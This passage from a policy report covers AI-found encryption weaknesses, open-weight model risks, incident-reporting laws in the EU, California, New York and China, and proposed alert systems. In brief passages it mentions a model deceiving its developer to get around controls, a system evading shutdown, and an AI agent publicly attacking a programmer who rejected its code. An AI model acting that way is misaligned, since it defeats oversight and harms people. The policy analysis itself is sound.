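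The deadlines set by those who did know were no help to governments that had not been briefed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should convert the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that this date was not optional. Both dates may be sensible, because a company with modern software can move faster than a whole country. A government with no briefing has to guess whether its own situation is closer to the companies' or to Britain's.

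Many countries follow NIST on cryptographic standards, but the short statement it published on 3 December (NIST, 2026) did not settle the matter. By Soghoian's account, NIST told organisations to speed up and promised a stricter timetable for retiring the old methods, but named no algorithm and did not seem to address the secret findings. Soghoian's main worry is that fear will lead to rushed upgrades that knock important systems offline. He wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST in the lead instead of the NSA.

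That would also help with verification. Britain has vouched for the discovery, and two companies with competing interests say they found weaknesses independently, so an outright mistake is unlikely. But governments that had to rely on press reports had no code to run, whereas they did for HAWK, and the December statement doesn't include even a hash that anyone could check later.

### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

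Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. When a discovery threatens systems in use, experts may need time to work out the implications and prepare a fix before the details become public.

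Goldwasser, however, argues against slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because many able researchers have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure that their encryption is secure. Mathematical discoveries also can't be assumed to stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.

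The HAWK result supports this argument. The researchers found the flaw while the method was still a proposal, when dropping or repairing it caused little disruption. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The argument is less conclusive for methods already in wide use. Each new attack on those must stay secret until the replacement is finished, and a thief could steal it from the company in the meantime. Knowing five attacks on an algorithm instead of one doesn't speed up its replacement. Pausing the search for attacks on only these algorithms would lose less than a general pause, as long as the companies could trust that nobody else was looking. They can't trust that, so Goldwasser's point about borders is strongest here.

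The US government seems to be moving the other way. Faisal's *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the NSA is weighing sweeping restrictions on this research. The proposals include security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work, limits on what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses in encryption, and a "first look" for the NSA at significant findings. The last proposal would turn December's order of notification into a rule, with one government's intelligence agency notified first. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research in the statement of 5 December, but did not mention that their own work was reportedly on hold.

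### If anyone could have downloaded the models

Project Glasswing could not have worked as it did if Mythos Preview's weights had been public, because Apple and Microsoft would have received the model on the same day as everyone who wanted to attack their software. The companies did get a head start, but it was short, as Z.ai released the weights of its own strong hacking model, GLM-5.3, within five months of Anthropic's announcement.

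The European Commission would not have had to ask for access, but countries without a testing institute would still have needed someone to warn them.

The directive of 12 June would have been close to useless, because no order to Anthropic could have reached the copies already abroad.

Releasing the model weights publicly would have made the most difference to the cryptography findings. Anthropic and OpenAI could say that weaknesses existed without revealing how they found them, because nobody else had the models. They could also add safeguards against their models helping with new attacks on widely used encryption. If the weights had been public, attackers could have learned from even the vaguest warning what to ask a model they already had. Repeating the discovery might still have taken a lot of computing power and expert guidance, but intelligence services have both. Keeping the algorithm's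 name secret would therefore have given less protection, and defenders would have needed to know the name sooner.

Downloadable models may reach that point anyway. If the companies made their discoveries by October, and downloadable models trail the best closed models in cryptography by the four to seven months that AISI estimated for hacking, downloadable models could repeat the findings between February and May 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI did not measure cryptographic research and the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems around that time, but Britain's deadline for protecting its most important systems is more than three years later.

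## What AI incident-reporting laws require when released weights prove dangerous

When AI companies found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, they and the US government chose whom to tell. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents. These laws could limit that discretion next time, depending on how each one treats a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Suppose that in March 2027 a university researcher downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and shows that it can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it that way. The table shows what would follow under four sets of rules.

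| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone report the finding itself? | Perhaps the developer, if it follows the EU's code of practice | No | No | Probably not |
| What triggers an incident report? | Serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Death, injury or mass damage, or a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Damage to networks, data or services |
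| Who must report? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Operator of the affected network |
| By when? | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 to 4 hours |
| Who hears first? | The European Commission's AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | State Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace or sector regulators, or police |
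| Would other governments hear? | EU members, in some cases | The US federal government, if the state chooses | At the state's discretion | No duty to tell them |

### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. Publishing a model's weights does little to change these duties, because the European Commission's *Article 53* frees open-source developers from some paperwork only if their model doesn't carry systemic risk.

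Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The researcher's test has led to none of these. Most reporting triggers in EU and Californian law require harm first, as Gomez and colleagues also found.

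Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. After the initial report, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

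The Code also requires developers to look for signs of incidents in research papers, police and media reports, and social media, and to tell outsiders how to report incidents. The developer should therefore find the researcher's paper, much as WHO's staff found the news from Wuhan. The Code mentions near misses too, but calls for data on them only as part of a report on an actual incident.

Commitment 7 is probably the most useful provision here. It requires a developer to update its risk report on a model, and give the AI Office the new version, if it has reasonable grounds to believe the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A developer that released its weights because they seemed to give little help with biological weapons would have such grounds after reading the researcher's results. But the Code gives the developer a "reasonable" time to finish the update, with no fixed number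 of days, and lets it judge for itself whether its earlier reasoning has failed. The Code also binds only those who sign it. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

The AI Act has one formal warning that doesn't require harm to have occurred. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel to agree. The Commission can then investigate, after informing a board on which every member state has a seat.

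This is the closest any of the four comes to a capability warning. The researcher could write to the panel, which could act on the evidence before anyone was hurt. But the panel may do nothing, and neither it nor the Commission has a deadline. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)), though a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

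Separate reporting rules, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A downloadable model is not a high-risk system until somebody builds it into one. Unlike Article 55, Article 73 requires national authorities to tell the Commission immediately about every serious incident reported to them. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, kept Article 73's deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days. But it postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

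People who modify a model seldom take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who fine-tune a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. OpenAI's seven-figure budget for attacking its own gpt-oss is probably far more than most people would spend on fine-tuning, but a third of a leading model's training run would usually cost much more. Someone could therefore publish a version with the refusals removed and have no duty to report anything.

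### California: a capability in the preamble, harm in the trigger

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and publishing weights counts as deploying a model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to the weights, or from their unauthorised modification or theft;
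- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of the model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur without harm, and it does not cover helping a novice make a weapon. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The developer has to report when that harm occurs. If an attack injured ten people, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

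The wording about unauthorised modification fits open weights poorly. If the licence lets people change the model, someone who removes its refusals has the developer's permission to do so.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so the risk alone does not trigger it. Large developers also send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, but these cover only risks from using models inside the company.

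This outcome fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The Legislature found that reporting will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the developer in this example need not report such a capability even after it has emerged.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had read the researcher's results could break this rule by continuing to assure customers that its model was no help with weapons, but not by saying nothing.

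Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. A health ministry abroad would struggle to identify the dangerous model from that summary.

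### New York: a faster clock for the same events

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that legislators first passed would have covered some events that only showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as theft of the weights. The final version uses California's four kinds of incident and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

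That threshold leaves out many open-weight models. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The estimate counts only the parameters in use for any one token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. A hypothetical model that uses 60 billion parameters at a time and learned from 40 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion operations to train, or 1.44 × 10²⁵. The EU would presume that this model carried systemic risk, but it reaches only about a seventh of the threshold in California and New York, so its developer would not have to report anything to either state, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

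New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it decides that one has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026)). This improves on the International Health Regulations because a company can't gain time by prolonging its investigation, as a country can.

Large developers must also give the state the names of three contacts who can answer officials' questions. These contacts are somewhat like a WHO focal point, but the state will not publish their names, so a foreign ministry would have to ask for them.

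The new office within the Department of Financial Services may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase could include foreign governments, although the drafters probably meant American agencies. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office write new reporting rules if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require reports of dangerous capabilities without waiting for a new law. A developer could object that such a rule exceeded what legislators intended, since they had just narrowed the trigger.

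Neither state's law clearly covers someone who fine-tunes another company's model, because fine-tuning takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The original developer may still have to report harm from an altered copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which says that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The enacted reporting section does not include this sensible provision.

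The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would override state incident-reporting laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had passed committee, including one with reporting duties, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### China: fast reports about networks, and a broad emergency law

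China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a legally non-binding guide for companies on emergencies involving generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity.

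The binding deadlines come from China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, and are the shortest of the four. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, central government bodies within two, and most others within four. The measures cover damage to networks, data and services. DeepSeek would therefore have to report a hack of its servers within hours, but not a researcher's finding that its published weights could help make a pathogen, because no network would have been damaged.

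China's Emergency Response Law may impose a broader duty on the researcher. It requires anyone who learns of an emergency to tell the authorities at once, and it counts sudden events that "may" cause serious harm as emergencies. In principle, this binds even a researcher with no connection to the developer, which none of the Western laws does. But a lasting property of a set of weights is hard to describe as a sudden event, and a scientist could not be expected to guess that the law covered a test score, so officials who want such reports need to say so.

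China's rules for generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer services to the public. A company that alters a downloaded model and offers it to Chinese users has to register it and assess its safety, just as the original developer does for its own service. It is less clear how the rules apply to someone who only posts altered weights online. Zhang and colleagues say that the current rules mostly address content and security, not catastrophes, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

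Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people to give details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory found that an open-weight model could break into a common program, it could tell the American company that wrote the program, but it might be breaking the law if it told the American government. The rules would not cover a warning that a model could help with a pathogen.

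### If the developer says nothing until an attack

Waiting for harm before requiring a report can delay a warning by months. Suppose the researcher publishes on 1 March 2027 and the developer does nothing. On 1 June, someone uses an altered copy of the model in an attack that kills 60 people. Police take weeks to connect the attack with the model, and the developer learns of the link on 22 July.

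If the model is large enough for all the Western laws to apply, the developer's report would be due in New York by 25 July, in the EU by 1 August and in California by 6 August. If more deaths were imminent, the developer would have to tell an appropriate American authority by 23 July. Even the New York report would come 146 days after the finding and 54 days after the attack.

Shortening these deadlines would do little good, because almost all the delay comes before the clock starts, as it does when a clinic takes weeks to recognise an outbreak. If New York cut its deadline from 72 hours to one hour, the report would still come 143 days after the finding. If the clock started when the developer received credible evidence of the capability, the report would come in early March, with nearly three months left to prepare. This rule would also produce some false alarms, because researchers make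 mistakes and a developer might forward every worrying paper to protect itself.

### Finders who are not developers

The researcher is free to warn people but has no clear duty to under any of these laws. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which California takes reports from the public, but the portal is for critical safety incidents, and its form asks for the date of the incident and why it qualifies. Someone with a dangerous test result would have to leave those answers blank or give ones that fit only loosely. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

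SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a serious danger, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it does not protect outside evaluation companies from retaliation. A consultancy that reported an alarming result to the state could lose its client and have no remedy under the law.

Requiring everyone who finds a dangerous capability to report it might discourage testing. Graduate students, for example, could avoid looking for such capabilities if a finding brought legal deadlines and a fine for missing them. A narrower duty on paid evaluators and government testing bodies would cover most of those with the skill to find these capabilities, and they already have lawyers and secure ways to send documents.

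These laws also don't cover dangers that governments discover themselves. If Britain's AISI or the American CAISI found that published weights could help someone make a biological weapon, none of the reporting rules above would require it to tell anyone abroad. EU health law, by contrast, requires member states to alert one another to serious cross-border threats.

### What governments share by choice

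The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have an agreement that protects it. Officials could use this provision to warn Britain or Japan, but they would not have to. If no agreement were in place when the danger was found, negotiating one would probably take too long.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its standard fields cover details such as what happened, how severe the harm was and which system was involved, so that countries can compare their records. The OECD also defines an AI "hazard" as something that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the researcher's finding fits that definition well. But the framework is voluntary and does not specify when a government should file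 a report or who should receive it. The European Commission (2025) aimed to align its draft guidance on incident reports with the framework, but the draft does not cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

The international network of AI safety institutes deals with capabilities more directly. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024, and it has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Members run joint tests and compare methods, so their staff know whom to call when a result looks wrong. Those contacts may be more useful than the OECD's form for a finding about public weights. But members have accepted no binding duty to tell one another about a dangerous model, and China was not a founder.

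The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to a treaty obligation to share warnings. Its parties "shall, as appropriate" exchange information about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. A model that helps people make biological weapons could come under that description. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and sets no deadline for passing on a warning. It also has a national security exception, which a government could easily invoke for a biological weapon.

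## Proposed alert systems for AI capabilities and incidents

Most reporting laws require a report only after harm has occurred, and a government that finds a dangerous model may keep the finding to itself. Since 2024, several researchers and policy writers have designed systems that would send warnings earlier. Two of these are detailed enough to test on cases. One is an American clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities, and the other is a flowchart for deciding which AI incidents need an international response.

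### A clearing house for capability reports

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a proposal from June 2024, would have people report dangerous AI capabilities privately first, as security researchers do with software flaws. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts, and its definition of "dual-use" comes from a US executive order. That definition covers powerful hacking, evading human control through deception, and helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

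A report would go through five steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability and tells the developer and a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The finder could be the developer itself, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The coordinator sorts the report by hazard and urgency.
3. It passes serious reports to a working group of defenders, led by the agency that knows the hazard. For hacking, that would be CISA.
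4. The working group checks the finding and organises a response, such as asking DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders differently. The gravest threats go to the White House's National Security Council.
5. The public learns of the capability only after defenders have had as much time as possible.

The drafters estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They wanted it to label each report by the action required, as CISA does for software flaws, using terms such as "track", "attend" and "act". They noted that people would have to agree on what the labels meant, since one official might call ten expected deaths "high" and another might reserve the word for a thousand.

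People who discover dangerous AI capabilities have reasons not to report them, and some of these reasons are specific to AI. A company may fear that the government will leak its secrets. A tester whose questions lead a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons might be prosecuted for receiving them. Confirming that a model can design a banned substance could require making the substance, which is a crime. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for those who report.

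### What the clearing house assumes

The proposal focused on the United States because most advanced AI developers were there, and left reporting systems in China and Britain to later research. Its possible responses include telling other governments. American officials could warn the Five Eyes allies, individual countries, or the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, but they would have no duty to do so.

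The system also depends on attackers either not knowing that the capability exists or not being able to get a model that has it. If the weights are published, attackers can get the model. Private warnings then keep some value while attackers don't know what the model can do, but that may not last. If a graduate student found the capability in a weekend, others probably will too.

In one of the proposal's scenarios, academic researchers find that an AI tool can help design dangerous viruses, and officials ask its developer to restrict the tool to people at recognised institutions who have a reasonable use for it. The restriction works only because the researchers test the tool before its release. Another suggested response, DNA screening that does not rely on similarity to known viruses, would still help after release.

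The government built little of the system. The executive order had required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department's AI Safety Institute continues under a new name, CAISI, so the government has its own testers, as the drafters recommended. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator or the working groups.

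AI companies nevertheless shared the cryptography findings of 2026 in a similar way, first with the US government, which then passed them to selected defenders. But the drafters had wanted an impartial coordinator, and the NSA is not impartial.

### Eight questions about an incident

Gomez and colleagues describe the full method behind their stress test in a companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). It sets out eight criteria that an assessor works through in order.

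| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard, unless the evidence is still weak |
| 2 | Is the incident in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has it done severe or catastrophic harm? | Escalate | Continue |
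| 6 | Does its spread require action by several countries? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7 | Has it done irreversible harm with consequences abroad? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could recur in other systems? | Alert | Discard |

"Escalate" means mobilising an international response. An "alert" passes on information or offers help, for instance to a country that lacks the experts to investigate. WHO has no public equivalent of an alert between an ordinary event and a declared emergency. The committee that split over whether to declare the Wuhan outbreak an emergency asked for an intermediate level.

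For the fourth question, assessors group incidents that share a cause and happen close together in time. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for the same behaviour appearing in different models. For the fifth, they rate harm on a five-point scale, where level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic.

The third question is the one that allows a warning before harm. It has three conditions:

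- someone has received expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained;
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

The health rules list diseases, including smallpox, for which a single case must be reported. Gomez and colleagues call this list the clearest precedent for triggers of this kind. They argue that a developer may see a terrorist getting help from its model but will seldom see the attack, so a rule that applies only after deaths are confirmed would depend on information the developer cannot have.

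### Fitting the questions to published weights

These conditions do not fit well with models that anyone can download. The condition about stolen weights does not apply when a developer publishes the weights, even though publication gives everyone what a thief would have taken. The condition about shutdown, read literally, would apply to every open-weight model, because no developer can switch off downloaded copies. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same condition to refer to a system that has evaded its developer's control, which is presumably the intended meaning.

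The remaining condition is help with CBRN weapons, which is arguably met if a novice gets expert-level help from a model during a controlled study. A high score on a written biology test meets it less clearly. Hacking ability is not on the list, so the findings about GLM-5.3 would not have triggered immediate escalation no matter how many laboratories confirmed them.

A finding that does not qualify under the third question moves on to questions about harm, but nobody has been harmed. The sixth question mentions open release and fine-tuning as ways for a danger to spread, but it asks whether harm is still spreading. The last question asks about an incident that someone "closely averted", which does not describe a laboratory result well. An assessor who read the wording literally could discard a well-confirmed finding about published weights. If the last question named such findings, they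 would at least produce an alert.

The method also rates permanence, *D*, from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can be restored). Assessors estimate it separately for four tasks: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that task and the two after it. Assessors begin with the worst value that fits the evidence, because they can lower a rating later, while starting too low would lose time they can't recover.

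Nobody can regain control of downloaded copies, so every serious incident involving published weights would start at 1. That describes the problem fairly, but it doesn't help an official decide which of two such warnings to deal with first. The official would have to compare how much damage each capability could do and whether any defence against it exists.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their questions on ten incidents, nearly all from a public database of AI incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

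| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spies used Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Many related cases across borders |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign using AI | Escalate | Severe harm from linked incidents |
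| A Russian-linked network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Other agents could do the same |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
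| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a future attacker's violent chats | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The method worked best on discrete events with an identifiable cause, such as the spying campaign. It also gave a sensible result for Moltbook. Security researchers got into the platform's database in under three minutes and could reach about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to spend money. They reported the flaw to Moltbook, which fixed it within hours. Little harm resulted, but other platforms might have had the same weakness, so an alert was a proportionate response.

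The ricin plot is the most instructive case for CBRN warnings. In November 2025, police in Gujarat, India, made arrests and seized chemicals for making the poison ricin, along with evidence that someone had scouted targets. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped, so the case did not pass the first question. If investigators had confirmed that AI had helped, the case would have been escalated immediately at the third question.

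The police and the AI company would have held any record of what the doctor had asked a chatbot, and neither would be likely to share it. If the doctor had run a downloaded model on a private computer, the company would have had no record. Gomez and colleagues conclude that because AI's part in a weapons plot is so hard to prove afterwards, it makes sense to escalate based on the capability, before anyone is hurt. This argument is good, and it is strongest for models with published weights. It also means that their first question, whether AI was a cause, is the wrong one to start with when assessing a capability finding.

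### How far to trust the test

Ten incidents is a very small sample, and the same people chose them, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Two of the ten overlap, because the false stories were planted as part of the Russian influence campaign. None concerned a finding about published model weights. Seven reached the third question, but none met its conditions for immediate escalation, which matter most for an early warning. Only invented variations, such as a ricin plot with confirmed help from AI, met or might have met those conditions.

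Some results also conflict with the written rules. The second question excludes no field, yet the researchers discarded the Israeli targeting systems because they were military. They thought this was probably the most harmful of the ten incidents, so following the rule would almost certainly have led to a sixth escalation. Under the first question, assessors should keep a case open while evidence about AI's role is weak. The ricin plot seems to fit that description, but the researchers discarded it and then asked whether the method needed a "hold for investigation" status.

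The severity ratings are also inconsistent. One passage rates the psychological harm from chatbots at level 3 and another at level 4, the threshold for escalation. The outcome was the same because the harm crossed borders, but if the scale's designers rated the same harm differently, officials in two countries probably will too. Most focal points broke WHO's much simpler two-yes rule at least once when researchers tested them on it.

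Gomez and colleagues propose exercises in which policymakers and developers work through real incidents together. Giving the same ten cases to several groups separately, without the published answers, would show how much the result depends on who is judging.

### What current laws would miss

The comparison with existing laws is more reliable than the test, because readers can check it against the text of those laws. Gomez and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the design of the EU and Californian rules, and a fourth in the definitions and data that any such rules need.

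Waiting for confirmed harm is the most serious problem for capability warnings. The proposal's example is a Canadian case in which OpenAI closed the account of a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI did not tell the police because the case did not meet its own threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The example is awkward because the proposal's own flowchart excludes the case.

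The laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each might rate only 2 or 3 on the harm scale, but together they led regulators in 12 jurisdictions to open investigations. Small improvements to open models can add up in the same way, as OpenAI's researchers warned.

Some legal triggers are too hard to apply quickly. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer cannot test for that by reading server logs. The researchers want regulators to agree in advance on signs that a developer can measure.

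Finally, a trigger is useless if nobody can see the event that sets it off. Most of the linked Russian incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence analysts and journalists connected them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend tracing how each kind of incident would unfold and asking who could observe each stage. If a model's weights are published, the developer sees the model before release, outside researchers may see the capability afterwards, and a hospital may be the first to see the harm.

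### A duty to report when a safety claim weakens

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring companies to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The company would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in the case, whether or not the event caused harm.

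Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training break into realistic systems. A researcher then runs an experiment in which several such people succeed with its help. Although nobody has attacked anything, the result weakens the company's claim, so the company would have to tell a US government agency within 24 hours of discovering this. The EU's code of practice sets no fixed deadline for updating a risk report.

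The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and order all relevant companies to improve their security. Ortega based these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

This trigger does not depend on where the model runs, so in principle it suits models with published weights well. It would cover a fine-tuned copy that does what the company said the model could not do. The agency's powers suit these models less well, because it could not contain copies already downloaded. The proposal also covers only systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and open-weight models usually trail those by some months. Even if a model were covered, a Chinese developer might ignore an American agency. Companies would have to report to only one government, so other countries would depend on what that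 government chose to pass on.

### Preparing governments to call one another

Other proposals focus on governments and give less detail about what would trigger an alert. Truby proposes an emergency playbook that sets out in advance who would co-ordinate the response and which channels they would use. Governments would notify one another through named contacts. This would help once everyone agreed that there was an emergency, but a dangerous capability in a model with published weights may not look like an emergency until somebody uses it. The playbook would therefore also need to cover capabilities that have been discovered but have not yet harmed anyone.

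Woods proposes using expert groups under the G20, the forum of large economies. Specialists who meet regularly could compare findings about any model, including published ones, and the G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. However, most countries are not members, so a warning that reached the experts would still have to reach countries such as Kenya or Chile by another route.

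Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that governments should not wait for a comprehensive treaty. It wants international bodies, such as the UN's disarmament office, to keep "off-the-shelf, but situation-specific, tools" ready for a crisis, because improvising everything would take too long. It gives AI-enabled biological weapons as an example. A draft agreement for that situation could specify who notifies whom and could easily cover published weights, though whether governments used it would still depend on politics at the time.

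An incident channel between the United States and China would be narrower than any of these and perhaps more useful, because companies in the two countries make most of the strongest models. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues for technical channels that countries set up in advance and use before publicly blaming anyone abroad. The two sides could exchange limited evidence and explain their intentions. If American testers found a danger in weights that a Chinese company had published, they could send their settings and results to Chinese testers, who could repeat the tests on their own copy. The channel would not alert other countries, so they would depend on the United States or China to tell them.

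### Secrecy and rivalry

All these proposals have to address the risk that a warning can teach attackers something. The American clearing house would restrict reports to those who need them, which is sensible for an unreleased model. Once a model's weights are published, however, prolonged secrecy mostly hurts defenders who don't receive the reports. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests a better rule, that officials should justify secrecy by citing a specific risk and review the decision later. Under that rule, the US agencies would have had to explain in December 2026 what naming the weakened algorithm would endanger, and to reconsider as systems moved to the new standards.

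Rivalry between governments is harder to fix with a rule, because a government that learns of a powerful hacking capability may want to use it, and one that receives a warning from a rival may suspect a trick. The clearing house proposal suggests that the United States could give credible signs that it did not mean to turn a reported capability into a weapon, but it does not explain how a country could prove this about its intelligence services. Findings about models with published weights require less trust because the recipient can test them, but a rival may still wonder why the warning came when it did and what the sender left out.

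### False alarms

A system that accepts early reports will receive many that are wrong, and even careful screening can leave more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a coordinator gets 500 reports a year, of which 10 describe a serious capability. If its first check passes nine of those 10 and 5% of the other 490 (about 25), it will send about 34 alerts, of which only about a quarter will be right.

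A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about eight real warnings and one false one. It would also miss another real capability and take time that defenders need. The results would be worse if the two laboratories made the same mistake, for example by using software with the wrong settings.

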